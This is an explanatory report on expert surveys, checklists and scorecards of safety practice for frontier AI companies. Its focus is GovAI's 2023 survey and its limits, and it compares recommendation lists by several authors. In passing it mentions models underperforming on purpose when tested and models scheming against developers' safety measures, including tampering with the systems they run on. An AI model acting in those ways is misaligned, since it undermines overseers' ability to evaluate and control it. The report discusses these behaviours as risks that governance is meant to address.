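# Expert surveys and watchdog checklists of best practice for frontier AI developers

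## What kinds of documents say how an AI company should behave?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also build large general-purpose models, and watchdogs now rate them too. Since 2022, researchers, non-profit groups and, later, lawmakers have written down practices these companies should follow, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, letting outsiders check the results, and stopping if the model turns out to be too dangerous. A "conduct standard" here means any text of this kind, whether it is a survey result, a list of recommendations or a table of grades.

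Outsiders took up this work partly because the companies themselves say their products could be very dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, tabulates the risk policies of twelve companies. Most of the twelve name cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons among the harms their models might assist. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

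In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no independent effort to write best practices for organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). Binding rules also came late. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but regulators could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

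The companies hold most of the evidence, including what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how a model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that companies keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a competitor that does not. Much of what outsiders have written is meant to change these incentives by making companies' conduct visible.

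### Four terms

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Its core is a set of if-then promises. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm (the "High" level), OpenAI would have to put safeguards and security controls in place. If a model could create unprecedented routes to severe harm (the "Critical" level), OpenAI would halt further development until its protections met a stated standard.

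To find out which level a model has reached, a company runs a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have observed in experiments that models sometimes perform worse when tested than they do elsewhere.

A *third-party audit* is an examination by an outside body. The auditors may examine a model before release, or they may examine the company to see who makes the decisions and whether staff follow the company's own policy. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists these as separate items in its full set of survey statements. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, defines independence strictly. An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management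 dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. The Code's safety chapter is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Engineers might use it to write code, for instance. Many safety checks happen just before public release, and a model can do a good deal of work before then. Schuett and colleagues asked their respondents whether a company should treat internal use like external use and assess the risks first.

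### Who writes the standards, and how

In an *expert survey*, the authors draft statements and experts say how far they agree, so the survey's authority comes from the respondents. The main example is from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts to respond to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. The results show how many experts favour a practice but not their reasons.

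*One author's list* gives a single person's judgement, usually with the argument for it. *Ideas for AI labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) is a reading list that collects the early ones, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) and Holden Karnofsky's *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (2023). Companies also wrote such lists. In 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint best practices for deploying language models.

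A *scorecard* goes further and rates named companies against its criteria. Scorecards differ mainly in where their makers use judgement. On a scorecard with *fixed weights*, the makers decide in advance how much each criterion counts towards the total. They still have to judge each criterion, but the total is then simple arithmetic. SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses this method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), writing for SaferAI, applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve company frameworks. AI Lab Watch also expresses its ratings as percentages. Zach Stein-Perlman produced it alone, and *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as unfunded and unaffiliated.

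When *a panel grades* a scorecard, the reviewers' overall impression counts for more. The leading example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, says it wants to create reputational pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public material and that only five of the nine companies completed the institute's questionnaire.

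*Company commitments* are standards that companies set for themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. *Laws* bind companies whether they agree or not. They include the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU Code of Practice falls between the last two. Companies choose whether to sign it, and more than two dozen had done so by December 2025, though the European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Under the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

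These kinds of document are less independent than classifying them separately suggests, because some people contributed to more than one. Karnofsky, who wrote one of the lists, also answered the GovAI survey. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote its study of frameworks and led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report*. So when two standards recommend the same thing, the recommendations may not have come from separate groups of people.

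| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish joint best practices; Yudkowsky publishes his list |
| 2023 | Karnofsky publishes his list; GovAI surveys 51 experts between 26 April and 8 May; the first companies publish safety frameworks |
| 2024 | Stein-Perlman launches AI Lab Watch on 30 April; sixteen developers sign the Seoul commitments in May; the EU AI Act enters into force |
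| 2025 | Stein-Perlman replaces his scorecard with a new one in May; the European Commission releases the Code of Practice on 10 July; SaferAI publishes ratings of company frameworks the same month |
| 2026 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the summer edition of its Index in July; the AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models become enforceable |

### Three grounds for calling something a "best practice"

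People use "best practice" to mean that the best companies already do something, that experts endorse it, or that the risk requires it, whatever companies do and experts think. Each claim needs different evidence, and a practice can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

The Code's glossary defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and governance that goes beyond best practice. In one recital, signatories recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. Schuett and colleagues relied on expert opinion to identify best practice, while SaferAI starts from the risk and adapts principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

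Outside audits show how far the grounds can diverge.

External audits were not yet customary among AI companies in 2023. Schuett and colleagues took some of their statements from what companies already did, such as dangerous-capability evaluations, but they took third-party model audits from individual companies' plans and governance audits from proposals in the literature. Since then, the change has mostly been in companies' written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company frameworks by a research non-profit, lists intentions to set up internal and external oversight among the shared elements. Yet Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their frameworks. In the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the reviewers listed independent oversight among the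 basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

Expert opinion gives an emphatic yes. Of the survey's respondents, 98% agreed that AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models.

If the case for outside evaluation rests on risk, whether a company needs it depends on the model. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own testing, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already counts as a safe reference. A modest update may therefore not need outside evaluation, but a model that creates new risks does. The appendix also excuses a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluator, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is based on what a company can manage rather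 than how dangerous the model is, so even a standard that starts from risk makes some allowance for feasibility.

Whether outside audits are best practice depends on which of three meanings the term has. They are not settled custom, but expert opinion supports them, and the risk argument justifies them for some models and not for others.

None of the grounds is safe to rely on alone. Custom cannot be used to criticise an entire industry, because if no company commissions audits, then audits are not customary. Expert endorsement is easy to get when the statement is vague, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. Experts can easily favour audits before anyone has specified who will examine what, with how much access, and what happens if the auditors object.

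The risk argument seems right for a technology that may create new dangers, since custom and opinion have had little time to catch up, but it depends on knowledge that nobody fully has. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well risk-management practices work in the real world remains limited. They add that mature safety-critical industries often have quantifiable reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Someone who borrows a rule from aviation therefore has to fill that gap with judgement, which means relying on expert opinion again. Companies can dispute that judgement. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On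 Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

### From experiment to law

Schuett and colleagues offered a simple model of how a voluntary practice might become an obligation:

1. Different companies experiment with different ways of governing themselves.
2. Best practices emerge from these experiments.
3. The best practices inform the work of standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
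4. Lawmakers codify the standards.

The survey was meant to help mainly with the second step. The paper adds that the steps often run in parallel in practice, and the history of the safety framework supports this.

Several companies began publishing frameworks in 2023, which is the experimental stage of the model. After the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies were supposed to publish them, and common elements appeared. In 2025 the framework became the first commitment in the safety chapter of the Code. Signatories promise to create a "state-of-the-art" framework, implement it, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. California wrote transparency about frameworks into SB 53.

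It did not follow the model's order, however. Public bodies were involved long before the last step, since the companies made their Seoul promises at an international summit. For the European text, the Commission appointed independent experts, rather than an established standards body, to lead the drafting, and they worked through several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. According to Bengio and colleagues, company frameworks still did not fully align with international risk-management standards as of early 2026.

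Lawmakers thus began to rely on frameworks while their content was still unsettled. Stelling and colleagues did their study partly because new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, so it matters what the frameworks commit each company to do. Early choices may also spread well beyond Europe. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard that may indicate the norms shaping expectations worldwide. On the day the chapter was published, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to set up regular reviews, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases.

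## What did the 2023 expert survey find, and how much does its agreement show?

Expert endorsement is one reason to call something a best practice, and GovAI's 2023 survey is the best-known attempt to measure it. The strength of this evidence depends on who answered and exactly what they agreed to.

### The people and the questions

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* describes the four steps Jonas Schuett and his six co-authors, all at GovAI, used to choose whom to survey. They started with sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society (think tanks and other non-profits), and a remaining group that included government, consulting firms and other tech companies. They then picked organisations within each sector and experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from outside those organisations. They defined AGI labs as companies that say they want to build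 AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also included Microsoft and Meta because those companies did similar research.

The 2023 survey used a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers chose people for their expertise instead of at random. They judged expertise by signs such as publications and role, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded. This response rate of 55.4% was high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers.

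Thirty-three of the 51 respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of these worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked at those companies. The named academics include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Ord of Oxford. All respondents answered for themselves, not their employers.

The survey's 50 statements came from companies' practices and plans, the literature, and the authors' conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents had to respond to 30 of the statements, and the other 20 were optional. They rated each statement from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree", or chose "I don't know".

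The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes. At that pace, someone who rated all 50 statements spent at most about 13 seconds on each, because the 11 minutes also included reading the definitions and answering questions about gender and employer. The ratings are therefore quick reactions from people who already knew the subject.

On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the authors also held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited. Twenty-one people attended and discussed how to create and implement best practices, and the authors reminded them to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have discussed the subject with each other and with the authors before they answered.

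### What the respondents agreed to

On the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly and 4.6% disagreed. The mean rating was 1.39, where 1 is "somewhat agree" and 2 is "strongly agree". For 49 of the 50 statements, more than half of respondents agreed, and for 28, more than half strongly agreed. The published response counts add up to 103 disagreements and 98 "I don't know" answers out of 2,285 responses.

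Seven statements reached 98% agreement, meaning 50 of 51 respondents agreed. Five of them are the first five in the table below. The other two were that companies should monitor how people use their deployed systems and that they should review research for potential harms before publishing it. The one remaining response was "somewhat disagree" for third-party audits and "I don't know" for dangerous-capability evaluations.

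The table gives the wording of thirteen statements. Each began with "AGI labs should", and two had a list of examples in brackets, which the table leaves out.

| AGI labs should … | Mean | Agree | Disagree | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks from powerful models before deploying them | 1.90 | 98% | 0% | 51 |
| run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 98% | 0% | 51 |
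| commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models | 1.80 | 98% | 2% | 51 |
| establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment | 1.80 | 98% | 0% | 51 |
| commission external red teams before deploying powerful models | 1.76 | 98% | 2% | 51 |
| pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected | 1.61 | 92% | 4% | 51 |
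| commission third-party audits of their governance structures | 1.34 | 86% | 3% | 37 |
| register upcoming training runs above a certain size with an appropriate state actor | 1.06 | 78% | 10% | 51 |
| notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models | 0.90 | 73% | 10% | 51 |
| notify parties who will be negatively affected by a powerful model before deploying it | 0.89 | 56% | 6% | 36 |
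| allow researchers from other labs to scrutinize powerful models before deployment | 0.72 | 59% | 15% | 39 |
| not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models | 0.64 | 57% | 16% | 37 |
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.44 | 42% | 13% | 38 |

(A red team is a group that attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A "state actor" here is a government body. The percentages count "I don't know" answers in the total, but the means leave them out.)

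The order of the top few rows means little. Pre-deployment risk assessment came first because 47 people strongly agreed with it, while 42 strongly agreed with red teaming. If five of those 47 had answered "somewhat" instead of "strongly", the two would have been nearly equal. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much larger.

Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, but respondents were more lukewarm than opposed. Only 5 of the 38 people who rated it disagreed, while 11 neither agreed nor disagreed and 6 did not know. Schuett and colleagues could not tell whether people thought the practice undesirable or merely unworkable.

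Four of the five lowest-rated statements would have a company tell outsiders about a model, or let them examine it, before release. The fifth would have it hold back a model that is too far ahead. Third-party audits and external red teams also bring in outsiders before release, yet both scored near the top, so dislike of outsiders can't fully explain the low ratings. Control may explain the difference, since a company hires its own auditors and red teams and can negotiate the terms, but has no such control over a rival or a government. This is a guess, because the respondents gave no reasons.

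The wording of the statements probably affected some scores. The statement on "enterprise risk management", a method for managing all of an organisation's risks together, had a mean of only 1.00, and a quarter of respondents said they didn't know. The authors concluded that many had never come across the term, and wrote that they should have described it more accessibly. The statement on releasing powerful models only through an online interface said labs should "strongly consider" the practice, while the other statements said labs should do something. The authors suspected that firmer wording might have lowered its score.

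### Did lab staff agree more than everyone else?

Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49%) worked at AGI labs. The paper's table lists 43.9% because respondents could tick more than one sector and the authors divided by the total of 57 selections. Academia and civil society had 13 respondents each. Nobody ticked "government", although three people preferred not to say where they worked.

According to the paper, lab staff supported the practices most, with a mean rating of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The authors call both gaps statistically significant and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. If they are right, this is important, because the people who would have to follow the rules want them more than outsiders do. There are two reasons not to rely on this interpretation.

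Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the ratings of lab employees and academics. The test pairs every lab employee with every academic and counts the pairs in which the lab employee gave the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. This count is the statistic U. If the two groups have the same distribution of ratings, U should be close to half the number of pairs. A U far from that is evidence of a difference.

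Comparing 25 lab employees with 13 academics gives 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U cannot exceed 325. The paper reports 325,295, which is possible only if the authors compared individual ratings instead of people. Twenty-five people rating 50 statements produce at most 1,250 ratings, and 13 people at most 650, which makes up to 812,500 pairs.

Treating each rating as a separate observation makes the evidence look far stronger than it is, because one person's answers resemble each other. Someone who often picks "strongly agree" on the first ten statements will probably keep doing so. We learn less about academics from fifty answers by one generous academic than from one answer each by fifty academics.

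The standard formula for clustered data shows how much this can matter. If each person gives *m* answers with correlation *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent answers. The paper doesn't report *r*, but if it were 0.2 and each person gave 50 answers, the factor would be 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 650 academic ratings would carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. The paper gives p < 0.001 for both gaps, but the p-values may not stay that small after this correction.

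The other reported value, U = 1,106,715 for lab staff against civil society, is harder to explain. Civil society also had 13 respondents, so U could be at most 812,500 even if every rating were counted separately. Either the test used different groups from the ones the paper describes, or there is an error.

The second reason is that the paper's tables show the opposite. The 50 item means listed for each sector average 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so academics were slightly keener than lab staff. The table includes 11 academics where the text has 13, which could account for some of the difference in the academics' average. But it includes the same 25 lab staff, and their average is still 1.42 rather than 1.54. Weighting each statement by the number of people who answered it doesn't resolve the discrepancy either. Academics rated the compulsory statements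 higher than the optional ones, so weighting would raise their average further.

The safest reading is that the survey does not show whether lab staff were more or less favourable overall. The authors published their code and the ratings but kept the demographic data private so that nobody could identify who said what. That was a reasonable promise to 51 people in a small field, but it means that only the authors can rerun the comparison with people as the unit of analysis. They also warn that the groups are small and that significance tests on such samples "can be capricious".

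Differences on individual statements are more interesting, although none was statistically significant. Lab staff agreed less strongly with pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (an average of 1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else), notifying a state actor before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics), and registering large training runs with a government (0.9, against 1.6 for academics).

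The gap between lab staff and other respondents on pausing is about two and a half times its standard error. That would look convincing if pausing had been the only statement, but with 50 statements, one gap of that size could easily turn up by chance. Other differences do not fit the view that lab staff support safety measures only until somebody might stop their work. Lab staff were more favourable than other respondents to letting rival labs examine their models (1.2 against 0.3), publishing the results of internal risk assessments (1.7 against 1.2), and holding back models far more capable than any others (0.9 against 0.4). As few as 12 people outside the labs rated some of these statements, so two or three people could account for much of a gap.

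### Is it a consensus?

Schuett and colleagues summarised the result on GovAI's website as "overwhelming support" for many practices, and their title described a broad expert consensus. Two years later The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two evaluators to assess the paper. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both evaluators rated it highly and found it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

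The evaluators' criticisms overlap with limitations that the authors had listed in 2023. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) mainly argues that the sample may contain too many safety-minded people and that it is hard to infer from abstract agreement what would happen in practice. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, a public summary of the two reviews, also questions how the authors chose and classified their statements and interpreted the results.

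#### Who counts as an expert

The authors looked for people with a track record in AGI safety and governance. They concede that their list leaned towards people they knew, and that those who responded may have differed from those who didn't. One named respondent, Robert Trager, gave GovAI itself as his affiliation. The lab staff were not a cross-section of their companies either. Two named respondents from DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, had recently written about the strategy of the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. No AI company's chief executive is among the named respondents. Agreement among lab staff therefore doesn't mean that their companies agreed.

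Non-response is the lesser problem. Even if all 41 people who ignored the invitation would have opposed every statement, the 50 who favoured third-party audits would still be 54% of the 92 people invited. Under the same worst-case assumption, sixteen statements in all keep majority support among those invited, including the one on pausing, which 47 people supported.

The same calculation cannot correct for how the invitees were chosen. If GovAI had invited 92 product managers, the results might have looked quite different. GovAI defends its list on the grounds that the field was small in 2023 and that the 92 people invited included a large part of its leading people. That is a good answer to the complaint that 51 respondents is a small number, but a weaker one to the complaint that people who specialise in reducing a danger are likely to favour measures against it.

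Still, selecting specialists is not obviously a mistake, since someone who wants to know how to run a reactor safely asks people who work on reactor safety. It is also unclear which way a broader sample would have moved the results. The paper recommends that future surveys include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They are used to compulsory inspection and might have found the 50 statements too mild, while commercial staff might have found them too strict. But the sample can't support a claim about "experts" in general. Evaluation 1 describes the support as extending across AGI labs, governments and civil society, but no respondent declared government as a sector.

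#### Where the statements came from

One evaluator noticed that the survey might be circular, because nearly half the people rating the statements worked at AGI labs, and some of the statements came from those labs' own practices and plans. Agreement might then reflect little more than approval of one's own employer.

The scores give only limited support to the idea that loyalty to their employers drove lab staff's ratings. If it had, lab staff should have rated practices that companies already followed or had announced noticeably higher than outsiders did. Companies were already running dangerous-capability evaluations, which lab staff rated at 1.92 and everyone else at 1.91. OpenAI had announced plans for third-party audits, which averaged 1.80 among lab staff and 1.82 among the rest. Statements that didn't come from companies could also do well. Incident reporting came from the literature,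 and 49 of 51 respondents agreed with it.

The list may still omit demands that no company would consider, because it was compiled largely from what companies do, what they plan and what a sympathetic literature proposes. The authors published no rule for including or excluding a statement, so readers cannot judge how much was missing. Respondents proposed 50 further practices, and the authors accepted that their list was not comprehensive.

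All 50 statements also recommended some precaution. None proposed anything a cautious person would reject, such as releasing models quickly so that society can adapt to them. People tend to agree with statements in agree-or-disagree surveys, and survey designers often include reversed statements to detect this. This survey had none, so its results cannot show how much of the 85.2% agreement comes from that tendency. The tendency cannot explain all of it, because respondents did distinguish between statements. Nobody disagreed with pre-deployment risk assessment, while 16% disagreed with avoiding jumps in capability.

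#### What agreement commits anyone to

The most serious criticism is that the survey left out trade-offs. An evaluator asked whether respondents would still favour audits or red teaming if these significantly delayed a product. The responses don't show this, because every statement described a benefit without mentioning a drawback.

The wording of the statements can hide disagreement. Respondents could agree that labs should establish "appropriate" restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, have a "significant fraction" of staff work on safety, and pause if capabilities are "sufficiently" dangerous, without agreeing on what those terms mean in practice. Hardly anyone thinks a company should keep developing a model that is sufficiently dangerous to stop, but people disagree about which models those are. Someone who believes no model will reach that point for decades can strongly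 agree with the statement without thinking that any lab should pause now.

The statements also didn't specify timing. The paper acknowledges that some respondents may have read a statement as advice for the present and others as advice for some years later, "as we approach AGI". Someone who wants companies to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services immediately and someone who thinks this will be necessary eventually would both have ticked "agree".

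The 2023 paper acknowledges that abstract wording may have raised agreement, but calls the result "a feature, not a bug" because a survey can identify the practices with broad support and others can then work out the details. Specifying all fifty practices precisely would have made the questionnaire very long, and respondents who rejected one detail of an audit scheme would have looked like opponents of audits.

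The survey was useful for setting an agenda. A standards body deciding in 2023 whether to spend a year on audit rules could learn from it that specialists would not dismiss the whole idea. But that doesn't justify calling the results a "consensus". Agreement on a practice in general suggests agreement on its details only if the details are easy to settle, and for most of these practices they aren't. The paper makes a similar point when it describes the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice as still very much up for debate.

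The ranking is more reliable than the overall level of agreement, since nearly all the statements were vague. If vagueness raised every score by a similar amount, the gap between audits (1.80) and notifying other labs (0.44) is still informative. But some statements were probably vaguer than others. The statement on capability jumps is fairly explicit that a company must give up releasing its best model, and it ranked second to last. The practices at the top may have scored well partly because their statements didn't mention what companies would have to give up.

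#### Conclusions that go further than the answers

The paper also concludes that AGI labs need to improve their risk management, especially the internal structures that oversee it. An evaluator agreed with the conclusion but could not see how it followed from the results. The objection is correct as far as the survey goes, because respondents were asked only what labs should do. The evidence for a gap comes from the authors' search for public information, after which they reported that labs did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. The survey adds only that most respondents would like labs to adopt these practices, though not with great urgency, since the three means were between 1.3 and 1.4.

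### The audit statement with a price attached

An example makes the problem of trade-offs more concrete. In the original, labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Forty-three people strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed, and one somewhat disagreed. Now suppose they had read this instead:

*Before releasing any model more capable than its last one, a company should pay an outside auditor $5 million, give the auditor full access to the model for eight weeks, and hold the release until the auditor has reported, even if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.*

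The figures are invented, but any real audit would have some figures in these places.

A respondent would first have to work out what the audit costs. If the company expects to earn $50 million a week from the new model, waiting eight weeks costs $400 million, and a $5 million fee brings the total to $405 million. The true figure is lower because some of those sales would only be postponed. Suppose that a disaster caused by the model would do $100 billion of damage. The audit would then be worth its cost to society if it lowered the probability of that disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

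Judging whether it does so requires estimating how likely such a disaster is and how much of the risk the audit would remove. Someone who thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster should reject the proposal even if the audit were perfect, because it could reduce the risk by only 0.1 of a percentage point. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 50 should accept it even if the audit removes just a quarter of the risk, because that is a reduction of half a percentage point. Both could sincerely have strongly agreed with the original statement, in which the audit cost nothing.

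The clause about competitors raises the question of whether one company should act alone. If a less careful company releases a similar model during the eight weeks, the public faces much the same danger and the careful company has lost customers. Some respondents would conclude that audits make sense only when every company must have them, and would disagree with a statement about what a single company should do. Others would say that somebody has to go first. Workshop participants mentioned the incentive to race as an obstacle to spreading best practices, but the questionnaire did not cover it.

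Most respondents (41 of 51) also agreed that labs should treat significant updates to a model much like new models. Combined with the rewritten statement, that could mean an audit for every major update. A company that issues four a year would then spend 32 weeks waiting for auditors. A respondent could avoid this by limiting audits to larger changes, but would then have to say how large a change must be and who decides.

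"Full access" is also a problem because giving outsiders complete access to a model creates another way for it to leak. Thirty-seven of the 38 people who rated the statement on espionage agreed that labs should protect themselves against it. Labs can do both, for instance by having auditors work on the lab's premises and machines, but that may limit what the auditors can test. Workshop participants listed how to allow outside scrutiny without revealing sensitive information as an open question.

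Even the rewritten statement leaves out what happens when the auditor objects. It requires the company to wait for the report, but a company could wait eight weeks, read that its model is unsafe, and release it anyway. The respondent is deciding whether a private firm paid by the company should be able to block a product if the auditor has a veto, or whether advice is worth $405 million if it doesn't. A supporter of audits might well accept one arrangement and reject the other, and the 43 people who strongly agreed in 2023 may have had either in mind.

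## What do the published lists of recommendations ask of companies?

Unlike the respondents to GovAI's survey, someone who writes a list alone can explain why a company should do something and what it would be worth giving up to do it. Four lists published between 2022 and 2024 contain plenty of reasons but much less discussion of these trade-offs.

### Who wrote them, and for whom

The oldest list is *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which dates from November 2017 but was not published until 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, wrote it for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. He thought no project at the time was worth joining. A good one, he wrote, would need leaders who understand the danger, the ability to keep discoveries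 secret, security against spies, a commitment to the common good, a deep grasp of how hard alignment is, and enough money, staff and computing power to stay ahead. He describes several levels of performance for each quality. For security, the "token" level means keeping strangers from wandering through the building, while the "adequate" level means that a major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort.

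Much of this follows from one scenario. Yudkowsky expected that, for at least a year, the leading project would have an AGI it could not yet trust with the task he thought most urgent, stopping anyone else from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who got hold of the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe. Because a single leak would be fatal, the project would have to be secretive and very secure. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually at several rival companies, with no moment when one theft would decide the outcome, has much less reason to accept the list as it stands.

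In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes. He disclosed in the post that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and owned equity in both. He asked companies to put good people on alignment research, to protect their models better than commercial incentives alone would justify, and to help work out safety standards. He also asked them to avoid unnecessary hype, because he put the chance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) within ten years at 10% or more, while alignment research, security and standards all seemed to be at a very early stage.

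Karnofsky also wants companies to prepare for decisions they have not yet faced. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable model, even one that might cause a global catastrophe, and they can replace its board. He suggests that a company could become a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives its leaders more freedom to put society first, and choose investors and employees who would accept the lost profit. He also wants companies to discuss in advance when they would stop training more powerful models and whom they would tell.

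Zach Stein-Perlman wrote AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* in October 2024, about six months after he launched his scorecard. The list covers only what a responsible company should do on its own. He says demands on other companies should focus on transparency and becoming responsible. Much of the list concerns preparation for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. He argues that before such AI exists, a company must be able to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the most capable governments, because a thief could use the model to build better ones quickly. The company must also be ready for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against their safety measures. He worries most about scheming during internal deployment, when a model that helps with engineering may be able to tamper with the computers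 it runs on. By the time AI can triple the pace of research, he wants outside auditors to examine the company's risk assessments and publish their own estimate of the risk.

Stein-Perlman says almost none of his list is original and credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with inspiring much of it. In *Ideas for AI labs*, in July 2023, Stein-Perlman called GovAI's survey paper the best collection of ideas for labs, but fifteen months later he linked to it as "an old list".

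Sam Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he published *The Checklist* (2024), though he presents the piece as his own opinion. He tries to identify the major goals that Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to meet for broadly superhuman AI to turn out well. He divides the work into three periods. In the first, which had already begun, the company keeps up with the leading models, learns to align the first transformative systems, and builds safeguards that would hold even if those systems tried to cause harm. In the second, AI systems do much of the remaining safety work. The third covers life after transformative AI.

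The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since offered shorter advice on its blog. Its first recommendation to an AGI company is to work with other companies and governments to stop the race towards superintelligence. Failing that, the company should invest in planning and transparency, because its leaders will have to make high-stakes decisions quickly and on limited evidence.

### Where the authors agree and disagree

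Bowman arranges his goals by period, so the table compares the three lists that go topic by topic. Yudkowsky's entries describe his "adequate" level.

| Topic | Yudkowsky | Karnofsky | Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Give a proven expert technical control and almost unlimited influence | Prioritise it in hiring; work with outside researchers | Do it and share it; give outside researchers deeper access to released models |
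| Security | Stop major governments from stealing the code unnoticed; screen all staff | Go beyond what commercial incentives call for; start early, since it may take years | Be able to bring in extreme security within about three months |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | No separate item | Help write standards that say which abilities are dangerous and what follows | Test before release, publish the results, give outside evaluators good access |
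| Governance | A board that fully understands the danger | A legal structure that allows leaders to forgo profit | Outside auditors who publish their view of the risk |
| Publication | Keep code and key ideas secret, even from staff who don't need them | Publish fewer breakthroughs | Publish safety work; generally hold back research that makes models more capable |
| Avoiding acceleration | Get two years ahead of everyone else | Avoid unnecessary hype and speed | Seek government help to delay far more powerful systems |
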